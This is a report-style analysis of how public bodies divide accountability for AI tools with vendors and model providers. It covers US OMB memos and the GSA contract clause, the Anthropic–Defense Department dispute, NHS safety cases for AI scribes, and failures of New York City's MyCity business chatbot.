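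If a regulator can't finish investigating the housing tool because the model provider withholds information, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the Office has to supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The council can't use that procedure, but as a system provider it can complain to the AI Office that the model provider has broken the Act. A council that only deploys somebody else's tool would have to go through its national regulator.

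## US federal rules and contracts for AI

The US government mostly instructs its own agencies on AI, through memos from the White House budget office (OMB), and leaves them to bind their suppliers by contract. A company owes little under a memo until an agency writes the duty into a contract, whereas the EU's AI Act binds companies and public bodies directly.

### Which uses count as high-impact

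OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, safety, or access to things like housing, credit and government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. This is sensible because an official with many cases to clear may simply accept the AI's suggestion.

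The memo also lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a post that every agency must fill.

The boundary of the high-impact category is unclear because two memos word it differently. The first memo covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision, while OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a companion memo on procurement issued the same day, uses "the primary basis". If a claims officer gives equal weight to an AI score and a doctor's report, the score is arguably a principal basis but not the primary one. The procurement memo says it uses the first memo's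 definition, so the first memo's broader wording should probably prevail.

### What stays with the agency

OMB requires an agency to test a high-impact use of AI before launch, in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in the real world. If the agency doesn't have access to the model, it must still test it, either by querying the service and observing the outputs or by sending test data to the vendor and getting the results back.

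The agency also has to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects on people's rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk signs it. The signature makes one official accountable for the use, which the "shared accountability" for Canadian pay did not do.

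After launch, the agency must keep testing the system and have people review it periodically. Its monitoring must be able to detect changes to the AI. The agency must also train the staff who use the system, provide suitable human oversight and collect feedback. People affected by a decision made with AI must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, appeal.

None of these practices requires the agency to tell people that it used AI, which weakens the right to appeal. Someone whose claim fails can still use the ordinary appeal process, but may not know to challenge a faulty score. The memo also sets no deadline for reporting a failure. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, but the memo doesn't give it a general duty to warn other agencies that use the same model.

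Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, but the agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. The rules do not apply to national security systems, which matters for the dispute with the Defense Department described below.

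### What the agency has to get from the vendor

The procurement memo covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and older ones when an agency renews them. It excludes common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

| Task | Agency | Vendor, through the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system | Use its own data, kept from the vendor | Provide access and enough time |
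| Monitor it | Evaluate performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter | Encouraged: monitor performance and correct unacceptable behaviour |
| Handle a new version | Reassess after a significant modification | Encouraged: meet the agreed standard first, or return to the old version |
| Announce new features | Consider asking for advance notice | Give notice if the contract requires it |
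| Allow a change of supplier | Include protections against lock-in | Make data portable and pricing clear |

If an agency withholds the test data from the vendor, the vendor cannot train the model on the answers. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

As the table also shows, the agency must notice when the system changes, but the memo only encourages it to make the vendor control new versions, and advance notice is something to consider "where relevant". An agency that forgets to ask for notice may learn of a new model only from changes in the system's answers. Compulsory notice would have been better for high-impact uses, because the vendor knows the date of the change and can easily send an email.

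### Disclosure, and what a reseller can disclose

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added a third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out an executive order requiring that language models bought by the government be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo also gives agencies a standard list of documents to request.

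For every language model, an agency must ask for the acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If the agency needs more information, for instance because the public will use the model, it can ask about the model's standing instructions, content filters, bias test results, and changes made by companies other than the developer. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding model weights.

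The memo requires agencies only to request these items, most of which large developers already publish. The extra requests should focus on the two principles, so they may not produce evidence on whether the model calculates benefits correctly. However, an agency can use the disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, if its tender says so.

Agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of an integrator's larger product. OMB acknowledges that what they can find out or get changed then depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate" through that intermediary. This is Cobbe's accountability horizon, and it limits even a buyer that spends billions on technology. The memo's strongest remedy is to make its requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless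 OMB extends it.

### GSA's clause: who answers for somebody else's model

GSA, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, tried to turn these instructions into standard terms. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, made the contractor responsible for any other company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI. If a small firm sold an agency a tool built on a large developer's model, the firm would be responsible for the developer's compliance with the whole clause.

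This gives the agency one party to contact, but the small firm can't inspect the model or order the developer to do anything. BSA, a software industry association, objected that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to model developers. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) pointed out that some developers have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting one.

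GSA's second draft, in June, divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with separate terms for each. This division resembled an industry matrix and shared some of its problems. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may never learn who is using its model. A senior Nvidia executive proposed instead that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

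*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration's AI contract clause, issued in autumn, passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
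|---|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms pass to subcontractors handling government data |
| Effort required on truthfulness or neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" on factual accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance issues are fixed | Until performance issues are fixed | At any time |
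| Contractor's liability for decommissioning after certain failures | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, with a cap set by GSA's contracting officer | Up to 25% of the order |

Applying duties to the subcontractors that handle the data makes sense for protecting data, the clause's main purpose, but works less well for faults in the model. On GOV.UK Chat, Anthropic trained the model but doesn't receive citizens' questions. If an American agency used a similar arrangement, the duties passed to subcontractors might apply to the host but not to the model provider, which would be the party able to repair the model. The agency would have to rely on the contractor to get the provider's help, or write its own terms.

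The clause handles configuration fairly well. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. A small agency therefore gets protections it could hardly have negotiated for itself.

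### Seventy-two hours

The March draft required the contractor or its AI supplier to notify the agency's contracting officer and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, within 72 hours of discovering a suspected or confirmed incident. The notifying party then had to send daily updates and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. FedRAMP's procedures applied wherever they conflicted with these requirements. Jenner & Block found the 72-hour rule unchanged in June. According to Wiley, the issued clause requires the contractor to report a material violation of the clause itself within 72 hours.

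The draft's definition of "incident" came from federal information security law, which mainly covers threats to information and the systems that hold it. The definition would therefore cover a stolen prompt log, but usually not a chatbot that told veterans the wrong deadline.

The March draft required a way for the agency to report faults of that kind as "operational concerns" without classifying them as incidents. Suppliers would need such reports because the same draft let their staff read government data only to provide the system or respond to incidents.

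According to Will, the clause separately gives the contractor seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, so the deadline would have helped little with Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, which went undiagnosed for weeks.

The clause lets the government look for such faults itself by running automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Under the March draft, it could run these tests at any time on the system as agencies used it, and the contractor had to supply the necessary tools. This lets an agency carry out its evaluation duty if it employs someone who can write a good test.

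GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. It took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled the clause to be added to its main catalogue of supplier contracts on 6 November. A formal rulemaking will follow with another round of public comments, so contractors may get some of the terms changed again.

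### USAi, a shared service for AI

In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies for free. Staff can use a chat tool, and developers can connect their own applications. Agencies can then decide what to buy without first setting up their own access to every model.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to reuse one another's resources, including assessments of how AI performs. But OMB's risk rules apply to each high-impact use, and the General Services Administration (GSA) can't know every way an agency will use a model.

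| Question | Can an agency rely on GSA's work? |
|---|---|
| Is the platform secure? | Largely, but an agency official must still authorise the system |
| How does the model compare with others on general tests? | Yes, for the version GSA tested |
| Does it summarise this agency's disability claims correctly? | No; the agency must test it on such claims |
| Are the risks acceptable? | No; the agency must review them and sign |

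After Login.gov, an agency should ask GSA for the results behind the second row, with the date and the model version.

### Have agencies done their part?

Audits published before April 2026 show how some agencies were preparing for the deadline for high-impact AI, but not whether agencies met it. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Clinicians were using two general-purpose chat tools with patients' health information. The officials in charge of AI had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre when they authorised the tools for clinical use.

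The memo was preliminary and did not find that the tools had harmed a patient, but without a formal way to collect errors, the department would have had trouble knowing whether they had. The patient safety centre had the expertise to investigate such errors, and no contract with a vendor could have included it in the discussion.

GAO reported the same month that four agencies, including GSA and the Defense Department, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Each contracting officer is therefore more likely to have to discover alone that the notice clause is missing. The finding is limited, though, because an agency can negotiate a good contract without recording how.

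### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

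Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit for surveillance, because the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The department replied that it had no intention of doing either, and that the law and military commanders should determine how a weapon or tool is used. It believed that a supplier could not have a veto over operations. It also feared that a company with such objections might restrict or alter its model during a conflict. Anthropic told the court that it could not switch off or change a model already running on the department's classified systems.

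The model provider probably knows best how often its model fails, and a buyer would be reckless to ignore a warning that a product isn't fit for a purpose. The department knows its missions and answers to Congress and the president, while Anthropic is unelected. A company has the right to decline certain work, but that right doesn't give it command of the military. If the two can't agree, the ordinary remedy is for the department to buy a different model.

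On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts.

The first rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's instruction and one version of the supply-chain label. She found that the measures were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and noted that the department could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version of the label, based on a different law. It gave more weight to the military's control over its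 suppliers during a conflict than to the company's financial losses. Neither ruling settled who was right about the limits on use.

GSA's March draft clause, published a week after the president's instruction, would have settled that question in the government's favour in contracts that included it. The draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the release followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

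It did not require the supplier to retrain the model, so a refusal learned in training could have remained, but the supplier would have had to remove a separate filter. Suppliers might have found the two hard to distinguish, and a customer would have seen the same refusal either way. Jenner & Block reported that the June draft dropped both provisions and limited the licence to each contract's purposes and scope. This seems the better rule for most agencies, because a benefits office can specify the uses it needs before it buys and has no reason to demand every other lawful use.

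The dispute had little to do with the work of agencies outside the Defense Department. The State Department nevertheless had to move its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model, and the Treasury stopped using Claude too. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi, so agencies that tried models only through that shared platform lost access to Claude without making the decision themselves. The platform made replacements easier to access, but it also let one central decision remove a supplier for every agency using it.

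Anthropic's relations with civilian agencies later recovered. In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that federal agencies would get 40% off usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase. For an agency still wary after the events of February, having no minimum may be worth as much as the discount, because the agency can keep a second supplier without committing much money to either.

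### Nineteen days without two models

The other interruption came from the Commerce Department. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. The article treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although an executive order in June had described the government's early access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

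The usual division of duties would have given no remedy to an agency that had built a service on either model. The provider could have fixed a fault, but it couldn't overrule the Commerce Department. The procurement memo directs agencies to ensure that the parts they need to operate an AI system stay available for as long as necessary. No contractor could have guaranteed that in June, because another part of the government it was supplying had ordered the withdrawal.

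The March draft of GSA's clause was also written for a more orderly change, in which contractors were to make a reasonable effort to offer a new major version alongside the old one for at least 30 days before replacing it. After a sudden withdrawal, an agency can compare the replacement only with the answers it saved from the old model.

Portable data doesn't solve the problem either. An agency could send the same claims to another company's model within an hour, but it wouldn't know whether the new model read them correctly. For a high-impact use, changing models could well be a "significant modification" that requires a new assessment, which the agency would have to do while claimants waited.

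The agency can prepare for another interruption without anyone's permission. It can test a second model from a different company before launch, repeat the tests when either model changes, and keep enough trained staff to process urgent cases by hand. These preparations cost money every year and may never be needed. But after two interruptions in five months, neither caused by a technical fault, an agency with a high-impact service would struggle to argue that a third was unforeseeable.

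## The English health service's two safety cases

American agencies have to test high-impact AI themselves, while their suppliers have few duties beyond those in their contracts. England's National Health Service (NHS) has one standard for companies that make clinical software and another for organisations that use it. It asks each to explain separately, in writing, why the software is safe enough for patients.

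### What each side has to write

The standard for manufacturers is DCB0129, and the one for hospitals, GP practices and other care organisations is DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the standards to 2009 and their current versions to 2018. Both apply whether or not the software counts as a medical device.

Both standards call for a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could contribute to harming a patient, the estimated severity and likelihood of each harm, and what has been done to reduce the risk. The log supports a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each side also appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, to oversee this work. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Health Technology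 Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that "top management" remains accountable for what an organisation deploys. In a responsibility matrix, the officer would be listed as responsible and the chief executive as accountable.

A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each customer has to write its own, because the same software can be riskier in a crowded emergency department than in a quiet clinic. The customer starts from the manufacturer's document. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, any health organisation considering a product can ask for that document and should receive it. NHS England's requirements for suppliers, *Clinical Safety*, add that the documents must be good enough for the customer to make an informed risk assessment.

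The manufacturer can also hand over part of a risk. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for a standard on referrals, states that some of the remaining risk "has been transferred (with guidance) to the implementers". Such transfers are often reasonable, since only a hospital can train its own doctors. But they let a manufacturer deal with a difficult hazard by writing that the clinician must check the output.

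### A missing allergy

An AI note-taking tool, or "scribe", listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, none involving a real patient. After a strict review, they found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The largest group of errors involved allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the scribe left the answer out of a note that recorded a prescription.

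Suppose a patient tells a hospital doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The scribe omits this, the doctor signs the note, and a colleague later prescribes a related antibiotic. The two standards would divide the work on this hazard roughly as follows:

| Task | Manufacturer (DCB0129) | Hospital trust (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate likelihood | Test the scribe on consultations that mention an allergy | Adjust the estimate for its own clinics, accents and background noise |
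| Reduce the risk | Make the doctor confirm an allergy line before saving | Have doctors check each note and enter new allergies in the record themselves |
| Watch for recurrence | Collect customers' reports and retest after changes | Compare a sample of notes with what people said |
| Report and repair | Correct the scribe and update its safety case | Report the error to the manufacturer and the national incident service |

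The likelihood is harder to estimate than the table suggests. Fox and colleagues counted 9.3% of possible errors as real under a strict instruction and 79.0% of the same possible errors under a lenient one. A trust that receives an error rate from a manufacturer therefore needs to know what the manufacturer counted as an error.

The doctor's check matters even more. Suppose patients at one trust mention a new allergy in 1,000 consultations a year and the scribe omits it from 5% of the notes, which is 50 notes. If doctors notice four in five of the omissions, ten unsafe notes a year remain. If they notice half, 25 remain. The manufacturer can measure how often the scribe misses an allergy, but only the trust can find out how carefully its doctors read notes at the end of a long clinic. Fox and colleagues did not measure this, but a trust could do so quite cheaply by giving doctors recordings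 of mock consultations and incomplete draft notes, then counting how many of the drafts they correct.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output, and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Checking for omissions requires the recording or the transcript, because the note itself doesn't show that anything is missing. Before buying a product, the trust should therefore agree how long recordings and transcripts will be kept, weighing this against patients' privacy.

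Staff should report safety concerns through the trust's own incident system, which feeds the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. If the scribe is a medical device, the trust should also tell the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), to which the manufacturer must by law report serious incidents. Most of this depends on somebody noticing the error. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, found that patients are often the ones who do, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result. Trusts could add a very low-cost second check by showing patients their notes and giving them an easy way to correct errors.

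### How many systems have both documents

No central body monitors whether organisations follow the standards, so in early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. These were hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts, and integrated care boards, which plan local services. In all, 204 organisations replied, and 178 of them could say how many digital systems they used. Those 178 reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

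| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares come from slightly different sets of replies, covering between 8,536 and 9,292 deployments, so they add up to a little over 100%.

A trust with a missing document may still have considered the risks. Some organisations had no central register, and one said that suppliers should provide DCB0129 documents by default but that it didn't record them. But when the software changes, a trust can't update a safety case that it can't find. The figures may also overstate how well the trusts complied, because Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the documents. They knew of safety cases that were barely adapted templates, or that one organisation had copied from another organisation without considering its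 own circumstances.

Other organisations had chosen not to do clinical safety work on old systems. One had started such work only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A council of safety officers has argued that software which has run for many years without trouble probably carries less risk. That is plausible for faults that people notice, but a coding error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease, went undiscovered or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

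Thirteen organisations reported both documents for every system. Eight of them were integrated care boards, which typically have only a few systems, but one was a trust with 50, about as many as the median trust reported. Full compliance is therefore possible for a fairly ordinary trust, though the comparison is rough because organisations counted systems differently. One trust listed only its "five core" record systems, while others reported more than 1,000.

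The safety officers are also a weak point. They typically qualify after nine to 12 hours of training, much of it online, yet may have to tell a chief executive to postpone a launch.

The study covered all kinds of software and left out GP practices, so it can't show how many scribes have both documents. It also calls the standards a legal requirement, which is slightly too strong. NHS England says that care organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which means they must take the standards seriously but have some room to depart from them. Parliament has since allowed for standards that are binding on care organisations (from July 2025) and on IT providers (from February 2026), but neither power will have any practical effect until revised standards are issued.

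### Warnings about scribes, and a change of rule

NHS England published the first version of its guidance on scribes in April 2025. In June it told organisations not to use tools that fell short of NHS standards. According to SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, NHS England also told them that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I registration as a medical device. That October, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) made the same registration a condition of joining a planned list of suppliers.

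The rule lasted about a year. On 29 July 2026, MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explained that a scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself, but not if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise a conversation for a clinician to review.

The change didn't remove a requirement for outside certification, because Class I devices don't need it. But the makers of ordinary scribes no longer have a device manufacturer's legal duties to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The Royal College of Physicians warned in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that responsibility for errors would fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates objected that the decision relies on doctors to judge products they aren't trained to assess.

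The College's other objection is that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. One of MHRA's own examples confirms this. A scribe that only summarises becomes a medical device if its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if its software is identical to that of an unregulated scribe. MHRA is applying the ordinary legal test, which depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, and it can reasonably say that writing up a meeting isn't diagnosis. But the omission is equally dangerous for the patient with the penicillin allergy however the scribe is marketed.

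Stanciuc reported in August that 27 different scribes were in use with no England-wide oversight. DCB0129 and DCB0160 still apply, but no national body checks that organisations follow them. The supplier registry doesn't provide that check either, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. The main national safeguard specific to patient safety for an ordinary scribe is therefore the pair of documents these standards require, which most deployments in the 2025 study lacked.

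### The company that signs neither document

The two standards assume that the manufacturer knows how its product works. AI scribes commonly use the same language models as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. The company selling such a scribe is integrating another company's model into its product. It signs the DCB0129 safety case, and the trust signs the DCB0160 one. The model provider, which sells a general-purpose model rather than a clinical product, may have signed neither.

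The model provider could still cause the missing allergy, because a new version of the model that writes shorter summaries may drop details that the old one kept. The trust's safety case would then rely on tests of a model that the integrator's customers no longer use. The integrator ought to retest the scribe and revise its own safety case, but it can do so promptly only if it knows about the change. Outsiders may be unable to tell that the model has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only give dates for their results.

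NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders signed jointly with MHRA, offers a partial remedy. It asks boards to make sure their contracts let them monitor performance and address new risks, including when the AI model changes. But the trust's contract is normally with the integrator, so this works only if the model provider has promised to notify the integrator of changes. NHS England's guidance on scribes also warns that the trust may have to meet a patient's claim if the supplier doesn't fully accept liability or lacks enough cover. The trust could still sue the supplier afterwards.

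Requiring the model provider to write its own DCB0129 safety case would probably not help much. The provider doesn't know which customers run clinics or how doctors use the notes, so it could say little about allergies. Integrators, like the Irish council with its housing tool, mainly need notice of changes and access to the old version. The provider could also disclose the model's known weaknesses, such as a tendency to leave things out. The EU's AI Act already requires some of this help for high-risk systems.

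NHS England has an opportunity to add such duties. Its 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but found that they dealt poorly with AI and that the means of enforcing them were too weak. NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It asked whether the standards should cover integration with other companies' systems and accountability for risks that pass from one system to another, but raised AI only as a subject for the accompanying guidance. The new power over IT providers might apply to a company that supplies only the underlying model, but NHS England hasn't said whether it will use the power that way.

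### An argument or a table

A responsibility matrix would cover the missing allergy in one row, "check notes for omissions", with the doctor marked as responsible and the trust as accountable. That row could be correct in every trust in England even if doctors missed half the omissions. A safety case has to explain why the trust believes the check works. If it said only "the clinician will review the note", it would lack evidence that the review catches omissions, and a competent safety officer should notice. Regulators first used safety cases in the nuclear industry, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, which contrasts them with approaches that assume a technology is safe because it meets technical standards.

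A safety case also takes much more work than a matrix, which somebody can complete in an afternoon. It requires tests, a clinician's time and revisions whenever the software changes. One trust in the 2025 study reported 1,115 systems. If it wrote a full safety case for each, many would almost certainly be templates with the name changed. NHS England asked in its consultation whether lower-risk products should have fewer requirements. They probably should, because a trust needs a detailed argument about a scribe far more than about the software that books its meeting rooms.

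Trusts could also share more of the work. Oskrochi and colleagues recommend a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for trusts to exchange their own. With 27 scribes in use, many trusts must be assessing the same product. They could reuse each other's hazard logs and test results, and warn each other when a scribe leaves out an allergy. Each trust would still have to find out whether its own doctors catch the omission.

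## Public bodies whose AI tools failed in use

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023 and kept it online after journalists showed that it gave unlawful advice. When auditors recommended more rigorous testing two years after the launch, the city produced a one-page summary of a test from 2023. By contrast, an NHS trust should have a written argument for why clinical software is safe before it starts using the software.

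Three other tools failed their public-sector users or left them unable to check the results. These cases involved police reports, confidential emails and a football match that never took place.

### New York's business chatbot

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a website the city promoted as a "one-stop shop" for its services. The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) ran the chatbot on Microsoft's Azure AI service. A contractor, Nuvalence, worked on it with the Department of Small Business Services. The city promised business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages.

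The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, first published in March 2024, reported that when its journalists asked ordinary questions, the chatbot answered that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take their workers' tips and restaurants could refuse cash. All of this is illegal in New York, apart from some narrow exceptions. One reporter did get the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one.

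A housing specialist at a legal aid organisation then tried the chatbot and found more errors, including an answer that landlords could lock tenants out. These testers knew the law and asked obvious questions, without any special access to the model, and the city could have done the same before the launch.

The city had accepted a kind of duty to monitor the chatbot. On the chatbot's page, it provided a form for reporting mistakes and promised to review questions to improve the answers. The page also had a small warning that the content might occasionally be incorrect, harmful or biased.

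Microsoft declined to discuss its role in New York City's chatbot with The Markup. Days later, the company said it was working with city staff to make the answers accurate and base them on official documents, according to *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024). When Offenhartz, an Associated Press reporter, tested the chatbot, it answered that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if the restaurant assessed the damage and informed customers.

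Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but refused to take the chatbot down, arguing that finding problems in use is how new technology improves. This is a poor defence here because the people finding the problems were business owners who could be fined for following the advice, though it fairly describes how companies develop many products. Los Angeles had been more cautious. Its chatbots used closely curated content and no language model, which presumably limited what they could answer.

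The city strengthened its warning, telling users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. But The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024) reports that when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning also defeated the tool's purpose, because it left café owners to check for themselves the rules they had come to the chatbot to learn.

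### The Air Canada ruling

Shortly before the story broke, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had praised the chatbot at a panel discussion. "That can't happen to government," he said, referring to a recent case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer.

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare after booking, but staff later told Moffatt that they could not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt.

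*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*, a lawyer's summary by Kirsten Thompson (2024), explains why the airline was held liable. The airline owed a duty of care to people using its chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which amounted to negligent misrepresentation. The award was C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

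Air Canada's best-known argument, that its chatbot was a separate entity, was the tribunal's summary of what the airline was suggesting "in effect". Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation by its chatbot* quotes the passage. Air Canada's better argument was that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website and the chatbot had linked to it. The tribunal rejected that too, because a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. New York's instruction to double-check every answer rested on much the same idea as Air Canada's better argument.

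The Air Canada chatbot ruling doesn't settle what a city would owe. It doesn't bind other courts, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. An American city may also have immunities that an airline lacks. The tribunal also didn't have to divide the loss between Air Canada and whoever built its chatbot.

Another obstacle is proving what a chatbot said. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a New York business owner without one might have struggled, because the city chatbot's answers varied from user to user and the city planned to delete most of the chatbot's data within 30 days.

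### Two ways to count complaints

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) re-examined the chatbot at the end of 2025. The auditors and the Office disagreed about how well it worked.

| Measure | OTI | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all answers | 71% of users who rated an answer |

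The two feedback figures are compatible. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 of them clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". Fifty of those clicks were negative, which is 71% of the clicks and about 2.3% of the questions. OTI counted everyone who clicked nothing as satisfied. The auditors counted only the clicks, which probably overstates dissatisfaction because annoyed users are probably more likely to click. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was right.

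OTI's accuracy rate was higher than the auditors' because OTI divided by a count other than the number of questions users asked. At the auditors' rates, roughly 80 to 170 questions a month would not have received an accurate answer.

The auditors got inconsistent answers from the chatbot, although OTI's weekly reports for August recorded none. When they asked about restaurant rubbish, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then answered the identical question in detail. It gave no useful answer when they asked about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but it did when they wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors pointed out that this inconsistency could leave people with learning disabilities or limited English worse off.

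The auditors recommended structured testing to find such flaws. OTI disagreed, saying it already did this, and supplied the one-page summary of its 2023 test. The auditors couldn't tell from the summary whether the test had looked for inaccurate answers. OTI also had no plans to move the chatbot out of its trial phase, so no one had a deadline for deciding whether it was good enough.

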